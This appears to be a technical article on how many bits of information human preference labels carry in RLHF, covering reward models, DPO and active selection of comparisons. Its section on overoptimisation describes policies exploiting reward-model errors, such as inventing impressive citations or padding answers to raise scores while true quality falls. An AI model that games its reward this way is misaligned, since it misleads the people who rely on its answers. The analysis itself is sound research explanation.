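These limits also bound the information in published datasets. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time and produced roughly 33,000 rankings. Those rankings would carry at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, if they all covered nine answers, and at most 151,000 bits if they all covered four. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons that it had collected itself, so the choices of winning answer carry at most about 1.4 million bits.

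More recent public datasets are of similar size or smaller. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of responses, and the combined label for each pair takes one of seven values, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. They describe it as the largest open multilingual dataset of its kind.

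| Dataset | Judgements | Maximum bits per judgement | Maximum bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 rankings | 18.5 | 610,000 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.4 million pairs | 1 | 1.4 million |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 graded pairs | 2.8 | 114,000 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 choices among four | 2 | 467,000 |

These totals are all under 200 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. The real figures are lower because the labels are noisy. If Llama 2's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, their labels would carry about half a million bits of information about which answers were better.

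The totals limit what a model can learn from the labels alone. They exclude the text of the prompts and answers, which the model also processes during training and which can contain far more information.

### Grades, critiques and edits

Judges can give more detail than a choice between A and B. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference chose among six grades, from "slightly better" to "much better" for either response, which allows up to 2.6 bits per label. Scoring a single response from 1 to 5 allows up to 2.3 bits.

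Noise takes up part of this extra capacity. In the repeated judgements of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These rates imply 0.38 and 0.13 bits of information about which answer is better. The average over all 75 pairs is 0.28 bits, the same as without the grades. The grades added almost nothing about the order of the answers, but they showed which labels were more reliable. The project trained and tested its reward model only on pairs where the person had a strong preference.

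Absolute scores need a shared standard as well. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected scores for single answers, and its annotators at first agreed poorly. Agreement on helpfulness reached a weighted kappa of 0.706 after the project removed unreliable annotators and reviewed every annotation at least twice. The project also had each annotator rate two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which made the scores better calibrated.

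The time a judge takes may also indicate how large the gap between two responses is, since judges tend to decide clear cases quickly. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning preference strength, uses a dataset of 10,461 pairs that records both the stated strength and the time spent.

Written critiques can supply much more information than the verdict alone. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were asked to justify each label in 10 to 50 words, and 44% of the annotations in Community Alignment come with an explanation. By Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English, 30 words contain about 150 bits, most of which concern the wording. But if a judge prefers answer F on leap years to answer C, and the two differ in eight ways that could each explain the choice, naming the right one adds 3 bits to the verdict and prevents the model from attributing the choice to the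 wrong feature.

However, people don't always know or state their real reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' justifications. Stylistic factors appeared in 5.9% of them and factors related to agreeing with the user in 1.4%, although earlier studies had found that both substantially influence judgements. The researchers attribute the low rates to their instructions to focus on substance, but the annotators may also have learned which reasons to write down.

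An edit supplies the correct text and shows where the problem was. In a 60-word answer, identifying one wrong word provides at most 5.9 bits, in addition to the information in the replacement. Storing the edit as a preference comparison reduces the label to at most 1 bit, although the two texts still show what changed.

Judges take longer to give more detailed feedback, but when they compare two long answers, most of the effort goes into reading them. Once a judge has read both, writing one more sentence of feedback may add more information than making another comparison. Developers benefit only if their training method can use that feedback, and a reward model trained only on which answer won doesn't use it.

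### Which comparison to ask for

Some comparisons are a waste of a judge's time, either because the model can already predict the verdict or because the judge can't tell the answers apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what their users want by showing them two ways of moving. They write the information in the user's choice as

information = H(choice) − average of H(choice | scores)

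The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot had the user's exact scores, because the user doesn't always choose consistently. The best question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the user is sure of.

Suppose a robot knows only that its user's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range if the user answered correctly, but few people could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues show that under a popular earlier method for choosing questions, no question scored higher than showing the user the same movement twice. The method had worked in practice because its search for the highest-scoring question usually failed to find that one.

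The same calculation applies to answers from a language model. Suppose a model knows the size of the gap between two answers but has no idea which is better:

| Score gap | Judge picks the better answer | Bits in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |

The verdict carries more than four times as much information when the gap is 3 as when it is 1. But if the model is already 95% sure which answer is better, a verdict with a gap of 3 provides only 0.17 bits, and if the model is certain, the verdict provides no information.

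Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from the new method and 15 from the old one, in random order. People found the new questions easier, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Letting people answer "about equal" helps a little too. In the version of the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, with their standard setting, the option raises the information about which answer is better from 0.16 to 0.18 bits for a gap of 1, and from 0.72 to 0.77 bits for a gap of 3. Judges who would otherwise guess can choose this option, so their guesses no longer count as preferences. The researchers also show that questioning can stop once the most useful remaining question isn't expected to provide enough information to justify asking it, because no later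 question will be worth asking either.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend something that seems to conflict with this, namely asking about near-ties. Their goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. For each pair, their method estimates the gap and a margin of error, and asks about the pair with the largest value of

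margin of error − |estimated gap|

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of 2 needs no more labels, because its whole range lies above zero. A pair with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 1 still needs more, because its range includes zero. A method that selects pairs by margin alone would choose the first pair, because its margin is larger.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. For 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, a method that uses only margins needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, while theirs needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, because a label on a gap of 0.1 carries only about 0.002 bits. This makes sense if every pair has to be ranked correctly, but misranking two answers of almost equal quality does little harm to a developer who wants better answers. Zhao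 and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

### When the answers are too similar

A judge can express a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, people's choices carry 0 bits about this preference.

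The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and then sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four samples from one model contained an answer with traditional values. Even if users were evenly split between traditional and secular values, a choice from such a set could carry at most about 0.15 bits on average about which they preferred.

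Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and so raised the ceiling to about 0.6 bits. Several standard training methods then learned preferences they had failed to learn from ordinary samples. One model with this prompt provided more useful comparisons than ordinary samples from all 21 models. Raising the randomness of sampling instead didn't reliably help.

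### Google DeepMind's experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested at Google DeepMind how much a careful choice of comparisons can save. They trained a version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, in a repeating cycle:

1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 small additional networks predicts the judge's choice for every pair of answers. Each network makes its own prediction.
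3. For each prompt, the judge sees the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. The verdicts update the reward model and the small networks, and the reward model's scores then update the language model.

The variation between the networks' predictions measures how much information a comparison carries. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they rate the answers as equally good, and the variation is zero. It is also zero if all predict 95%. It is large when half predict 95% and the other half 5%, because the predicted gap between the answers is then large but its direction is unknown.

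One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 choices, in which the starting model writes all the answers and the reward model trains once. Each choice carries at most one bit, so the method used fewer than 20,000 bits, compared with up to 200,000 for ordinary training. Part of the saving came from updating the models after every batch, which improved results considerably even with randomly chosen pairs. These updates required adding a small positive number to every training signal, without which performance rose and then collapsed.

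The experiment used a simulated judge instead of people. The judge was a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored each answer and then drew a verdict at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Its noise therefore had exactly the form that the learning method assumes, and its standards stayed the same throughout. The experiment also used this judge to evaluate the trained models. The saving could be smaller with human judges.

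Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion choices in ordinary training, a thousandfold saving. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves. A billion choices is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the training set, and small errors in b would change the result enormously. The tenfold saving is a measurement, at least for this judge.

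### Large gaps or uncertain ones

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open language models, selected two of them by one of nine methods, and had a large language model judge which was better. They then used the pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation. The table gives the improvement in percentage points for five of the methods.

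| How the method chooses the pair | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the verdict (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Highest and lowest of randomly drawn score estimates (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

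Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse language model than choosing at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, though the difference is within the noise that Melikidze and colleagues measured. The two methods designed to find large gaps did well for both models. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of their advantage over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by a language model.

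The last row helps to explain the conflict. DeltaQwen uses no judge at all and simply assumes that the model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than the one with 0.6 billion. The label is completely predictable, so it carries 0 bits. Yet these pairs produced the best language model, and the worst reward model of the five. When developers train a language model directly on pairs, it learns from the text of a good answer and the contrast with a bad one, whether or not anyone could have predicted the label. A reward model has to learn which answers people prefer in cases where this isn't obvious, so it depends more on informative labels and varied pairs. (DeltaQwen also lost much of its advantage with two other training methods, while random pairs did remarkably well there.)

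By the Bradley–Terry calculation, the most informative pair has a large gap and an unknown direction, so Melikidze and colleagues are too broad in concluding that reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal for collecting preference data. DeltaUCB will often find these informative pairs because it searches for the largest plausible gap. Pairs that stay uncertain after many labels tend to be near-ties, which carry little information however uncertain their outcome is.

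Asghari and colleagues use both kinds of pair. Their system asks the judge about the pair with the most uncertain verdict, where a label is informative. It also trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, which provide a clear contrast to learn from and need no label because the reward model scores them.

The case for large gaps between answers may be stronger with human judges, who choose less reliably when the answers are close. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average, so it could separate answers that a tired annotator would call equal.

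## How a reward model carries human judgements to new outputs

A set of 20,000 comparisons covers at most 40,000 answers, but a policy may write millions of answers during training. People can't read them all, so the reward model scores the rest.

### One comparison, step by step

For a prompt x and an answer y, the pretrained language model inside a reward model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y). The replacement for its last layer, called a scalar head, is a list of weights u that turns h into a single score:

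r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The dot stands for multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. If the judge preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the logistic loss on that comparison is

loss = −log₂ p, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

The reward model's loss on a comparison is −log₂ p, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability it gave to the judge's choice. A model that scores all answers equally has a loss of 1 bit per comparison. A model whose average loss on new comparisons is 0.8 bits has learned to predict an average of 0.2 bits per verdict.

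Suppose the judge prefers leap-year answer F, which mentions the exception for century years, to answer C, which doesn't. To keep the arithmetic short, let h contain only two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer mentions the exception, and the second is 1 if the answer has at most two sentences, so h is (1, 1) for F and (0, 1) for C. If the weights start at −0.5 and 0.2, F scores −0.3 and C scores 0.2. The gap is −0.5, so p is 38% and the loss is 1.41 bits.

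Training changes the weights by

η · (1 − p) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where η sets the step size. With η = 0.5, the weight for the exception rises by 0.31 to −0.19, and the loss falls to 1.14 bits. The weight for length stays the same, because both answers are short. Every other answer that mentions the exception also gains 0.31 points, including answers that nobody has read. Had F also been the only short answer, brevity would have gained as much credit as the exception, whatever the judge's real reason was.

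A real hidden representation has thousands of entries, few with an obvious meaning, and training changes the whole network as well as the head. The factor 1 − p still works the same way. It is 0.62 in this example but only 0.05 for a verdict that the reward model already predicts with 95% confidence, so training concentrates on the verdicts the model gets wrong.

The loss uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how scores compare across prompts. This matters when developers keep the highest-scoring answers from a large pool. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on human ratings, with and without each prompt's average rating. The larger of these models were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt when trained without the averages (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%).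 But when each model selected the top 30% of all answers, people's ratings were 0.12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the answers selected by the models trained without the averages.

### From scores to a new policy

The standard algorithm for training the policy on the reward model's scores, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model π₀. At the optimum, the new policy is

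π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ninth and tenth leap-year answers had scores of 1.9 and −0.7. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the ninth against the tenth by e^2.6, or about 13. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 180.

### How many of the bits come from people

Let X be what people prefer and L the 20,000 verdicts. Let W be everything else that goes into training, namely the pretrained networks, the prompts, the answers that people compared and the random numbers. The reward model, the new answers, their scores and the final policy all result from computation on L and W. By the data processing inequality,

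I(X; policy | W) ≤ I(X; L | W) ≤ H(L) ≤ 20,000 bits

The reward model's scores contain at most 20,000 bits from people, whether it scores a thousand outputs or a million. For a million outputs, that is 0.02 bits per output, even though the scores take up 16 million bits of storage at 16 bits each. If each judge is wrong 16% of the time, the labels carry about 7,300 bits about which answers are better.

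The reward model applies people's judgements to new answers but adds no judgements of its own. It can score new answers well because the pretrained network already represents many of the differences that people care about. In the leap-year example, one verdict changed the scores of many answers because h already recorded which ones mention the exception. If the reward model starts from a stronger network than the policy, the policy can also pick up knowledge that comes from that network's pretraining rather than from the judges.

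### Why the detour through a reward model can help

Training a policy directly on human comparisons often works worse than training it with a reward model fitted to them, even though the reward model can only lose information from the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

The direct method in their study is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the score:

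r(x, y) = β · ln [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a score for every answer. The term with Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. DPO puts the implied scores into the logistic loss and adjusts the policy itself. Suppose training has made F twice as likely as at the start and C half as likely. With β = 0.1, the gap between their scores is 0.1 · ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the judge prefers F. Because the judge did prefer F, DPO continues to raise the probability of F relative to that of C.

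Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. The main condition is that the available reward models can express exactly the scores that the available policies can imply. Both routes then minimise the same loss over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning only converts the reward model's scores back into the policy that implies them. The result also holds with a KL penalty, provided the best policy is among those available.

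Another of their theorems covers SPIN, a method that treats a human-written example as the winner and the model's own output as the loser. In SPIN's simplest form, the average update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the examples. The model's own outputs contribute nothing on average, because the method penalises them all equally and so doesn't favour any of them.

The experiments gave a different result from the theory. Swamy and colleagues used 92,900 of the comparisons of Reddit summaries and language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same comparisons. Both routes used DPO so that the algorithm would be the same. On the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o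 judged the results.

Training with a reward model outperformed training directly on the comparisons by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods used only a fraction of the comparisons. Without any new human labels, training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, and it helped more than a second pass of direct training did.

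Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of extra machine-labelled pairs made almost no difference, so the pairs weren't helping simply by making optimisation easier. Reward models kept their advantage even when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so the advantage didn't come simply from making better use of varied data. Both routes used the same KL penalty, so that couldn't explain the gap either. Reward models did judge unfamiliar summaries better than DPO's implied scores, but they were also better on familiar ones, which itself needed an explanation.

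Swamy and colleagues propose that judging outputs is simpler to learn than producing them. In a maze, a few comparisons between paths that reach the exit and paths that don't can train a reward model to recognise success. To learn the route directly, a policy needs comparisons that show which way to turn at every junction. Training with a reward model first learns a simple reward model and then looks for the policy that scores best under it, so it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this is equivalent to direct training restricted to those policies.

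This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the restriction is an assumption built into the training, not extra information from people. Ten bits can single out one candidate among 1,024, but not one among a million. So the same labels are more useful when there are fewer policies to choose from, as long as a good one is still among them.

Results with reward models of different sizes fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. If the explanation is correct, the advantage should also vanish when producing an output is as simple as judging it. Using a reward model gained only about 1 point with two-word summaries, and nothing when the score was the number of words shared with a human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a model would have to know the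 human-written summaries, which it could then copy.

These tests used small models and one kind of task, and two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in more than difficulty. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against a related explanation, that DPO's implied scores are worse because the policy also has to learn to write good answers. They prove that a policy's implied scores can be accurate even if it can't write correct answers. The policy can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one without raising the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a probability of one in a trillion to only about one in 45 million.

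One experiment used round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are easy to check but hard to find. DPO's implied scores identified the valid trip in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a reward model with a scalar head, but the policy never produced a valid trip.

Razin and colleagues think scalar heads usually do better because of how they process wording. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens, which may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. A scalar head works from the hidden representation, which can be similar for two texts with the same meaning. In their tests, scalar heads were better at judging paraphrased and translated answers, while DPO's implied scores were at least as good when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The simplicity of judging may still explain the results on summaries, but the round trips show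 that reward models don't always have an advantage when a task is much easier to judge than to do.

### When direct training does as well or better

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two routes when the reward model or the policy is too limited for its job. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, they find the following:

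| Can the reward model represent people's preferences? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward-model route is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same scores; otherwise either can win |

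When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express the same scores, DPO can outperform training with a reward model if it uses new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. New comparisons don't always let DPO match that approach when only the policy is limited.

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 matched the two middle rows. The reward-model route did better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO with new comparisons did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

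When data are limited, a reward model tends to do better than DPO. Suppose people care about only k = 10 of d = 1,000 features of an answer. With n comparisons, a reward model that searches for a small set of relevant features can have an error of about k · ln d / n, or 69/n. DPO's error is about d/n, or 1,000/n, so it needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. DPO needs more because it has to learn how good each next token is, which depends on everything the starting model might write afterwards. That value can depend on all 1,000 features even if people care about only 10.

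The proof covers only two-token answers, and the search it assumes would be impractical with many features. Shi and colleagues also give a guarantee for a practical search, but it is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better than DPO's implied scores as the number of comparisons fell.

Direct training is therefore a good choice when the reward model would be too weak to capture what people want, or when there are enough comparisons to determine the policy's behaviour in detail. It also avoids the extra computation and instability of reinforcement learning.

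### What one scored answer can teach

The scoring of new answers has an information limit of its own. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman (2025) derives how much a policy can learn from one episode, meaning one sampled answer and its score. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy by

G = S · A

where S is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely, and A, the advantage, is the score minus an average score. Let R be the reward function, which is unknown to the policy. The policy writes its answer before anything scores it, so S contains no information about R beyond what earlier training already provided. Given that earlier training,

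I(G;R) ≤ I(S,A;R) = I(S;R) + I(A;R | S) = I(A;R | S) ≤ H(A)

The first step follows from the data processing inequality, since G depends on R only through S and A. The next step uses the chain rule, where I(S;R) is zero and drops out. If A can take B different values, H(A) is at most log₂ B. A pass-or-fail reward therefore provides at most 1 bit of information per answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

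The derivation makes several assumptions:

- Each episode has a single score, and the algorithm uses it only through A. An algorithm that also learns to predict its surroundings could learn more.
- The score has a limited number of possible values. A reward model's 16-bit score raises the limit from 1 bit to 16.
- The answer itself reveals nothing about the reward function. A user's reply or an error message in the middle of an episode could do so.

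The limit can also be far above what the policy learns. If every answer fails, A is always zero and the policy learns nothing.

Schulman trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. Adjusting only 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion. This is consistent with the limit of 320,000 bits, but it doesn't measure how many the model absorbed. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that so few bits can be enough because they all concern success at the task.

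In RLHF, R is the reward model, not the people whose verdicts trained it. A million answers with 1-bit scores could give the policy up to a million bits of information about the reward model, but at most 20,000 of those bits come from the verdicts. The rest reflect the reward model's pretraining, random starting weights and mistakes.

### Learning the reward model's errors

One can write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error:

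r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + e(x, y)

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) shows that each policy update has two parts. One raises the probability of better answers, and the other raises the probability of answers that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation happens when the second part dominates, so the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Even a very accurate reward model can cause this. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one in 100,000. The exceptions contain a trick, such as an impressive but invented citation, which earns a score of 10 although their true quality is −3. There is a 67% chance that none of the 40,000 answers in the comparisons contains the trick, so the reward model probably never had a chance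 to learn about it. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

| Penalty β | Answers with the trick | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 2.1% | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 12% | 2.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.67 | 91% | 9.27 | −2.61 |

As the penalty weakens, true quality first rises and then collapses, while the reward model's score keeps rising. This reward model would correctly rank 99.998% of random pairs of answers from the starting model.

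A more familiar error is treating length as a sign of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model that has learned to do this because people often preferred the longer of two answers. The policy can then write needlessly long answers that score well but are less useful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation systematically in 2022, using a stronger "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. The policy's score from the ordinary reward model kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between the two grew predictably with the amount of optimisation. It also reports overoptimisation in DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

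### How accurate reward models are

Reward models have improved a great deal on standard tests. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the better answer in 42% of the hard pairs, worse than guessing. A newer one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, reached 93.5%.

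*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one good answer out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84.1%. It scored 98% at recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66% at checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

Predicting people's actual choices is harder still. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted the human choice in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while a proprietary one reached 74% and 88%. If all pairs are equally hard, 57% accuracy corresponds to about 0.015 bits of information per verdict, and 74% to about 0.17. Part of the shortfall comes from errors by the human judges. If they err 16% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their choices.

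Test accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy a reward model will produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO, and two comparable tests had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that started from a model unrelated to the policy can lead to a much worse result, even if it scores higher on the test. A fixed set of test answers can't show how a reward model will perform on the answers that a particular policy learns to write.

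### Fresh comparisons

The reward model learned from answers by earlier models, and the policy gradually stops writing answers like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces this mismatch by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would still be likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on current outputs without new labels, but weighting can't teach it about a trick that appears in none of the old comparisons.

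New comparisons can correct the reward model's error if they use the current policy's outputs. In the example with the trick, another 20,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers would contain only 0.4 answers with the trick on average. Once training with β = 1 has raised the trick's share to 12%, about 208 of every 1,000 random pairs contain one answer with the trick and one ordinary answer. In a typical such pair, the reward model gives the ordinary answer about a 0.01% chance of winning, while a judge would choose it 98% of the time. When the judge does choose it, the factor 1 − p in the update is almost 1, about 20 times as large as for a verdict that the reward model predicts with 95% confidence.

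Training makes it common for the model to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so people can see and correct the reward model's errors. This helps explain why Asghari and colleagues needed far fewer labels when they collected comparisons during training.

However, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* points out that by the time new comparisons have corrected one error, the policy has already moved towards it and may go on to exploit another. It proposes updating the policy in a way that accounts for how its outputs will affect the next reward model, which discourages overrated answers before people have judged them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarises work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. One possible reason is that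 the remaining errors are rarer, so more of the new verdicts only confirm what the reward model already predicts.

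## Whether the base model already knows what the labels say

Base models train on large numbers of reviews, marked essays, corrections and arguments about good writing, so they may be able to predict many of a judge's choices without seeing any labels. When training on human judgements improves a model, the labels may have taught it new facts about what people want, or the model may already have been capable of the wanted behaviour, along with many others, and the labels may only have indicated which one to show.

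These readings make different predictions about the number of labels. Let C be the standard by which the judges choose, such as accuracy or brevity, and L their labels on a given set of answers. The entropy of the labels has two parts:

H(L) = I(L;C) + H(L | C)

The first part is what the labels reveal about the standard, and it can't exceed H(C). If the base model represents 1,000 equally plausible standards, this is at most 10 bits, however many labels people provide. With annotators who err 16% of the time, about 28 well-chosen comparisons could be enough to identify the right one. The second part contains the annotators' errors and anything else the standard doesn't predict, such as the return period in the shop example. More labels should keep helping if they supply new facts, but the gains should level off early if they only indicate a standard.

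### Labels that a model finds for itself

A direct way to test the second reading is to take the human labels away. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method they call internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that fit together according to the base model. The developer supplies unlabelled examples and a claim to judge, such as that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The model then labels the claim true or false for each example. The search tries to maximise

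score = α · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and α a number that balances the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. On its own it would often favour giving every example the same label. The second term prevents this, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

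One illustration in the paper has four claims. Two compare lying with honesty, in opposite directions, and two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label four claims, and ruling out contradictions leaves four. Predictability favours the two that apply one standard throughout, either condemning both lying and cheating or approving of both. The choice between those two depends on what the model associates with the word "harmless", which appears in the claims. The developer chose that word, but the model learned its meaning from text that people wrote.

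The method can't try every labelling of thousands of examples, so it starts with eight random labels and then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most probable label given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck with poor early choices, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama base models on three tasks, each with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy in per cent.

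| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (one annotator per pair) | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Without examples or training, the base models did little better than guessing on these tasks. The coherent labels nearly matched correct labels on the first two tasks and beat crowdsourced labels on the third.

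The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because the rule against contradictions was based on the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if both were true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. For a question with six answers, this leaves two of the 64 possible labellings, so the rule supplies five of the six bits. Recognising one obviously false answer is then enough to label the rest. However, Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made the results on this task only moderately worse, so this leak of the correct labels probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

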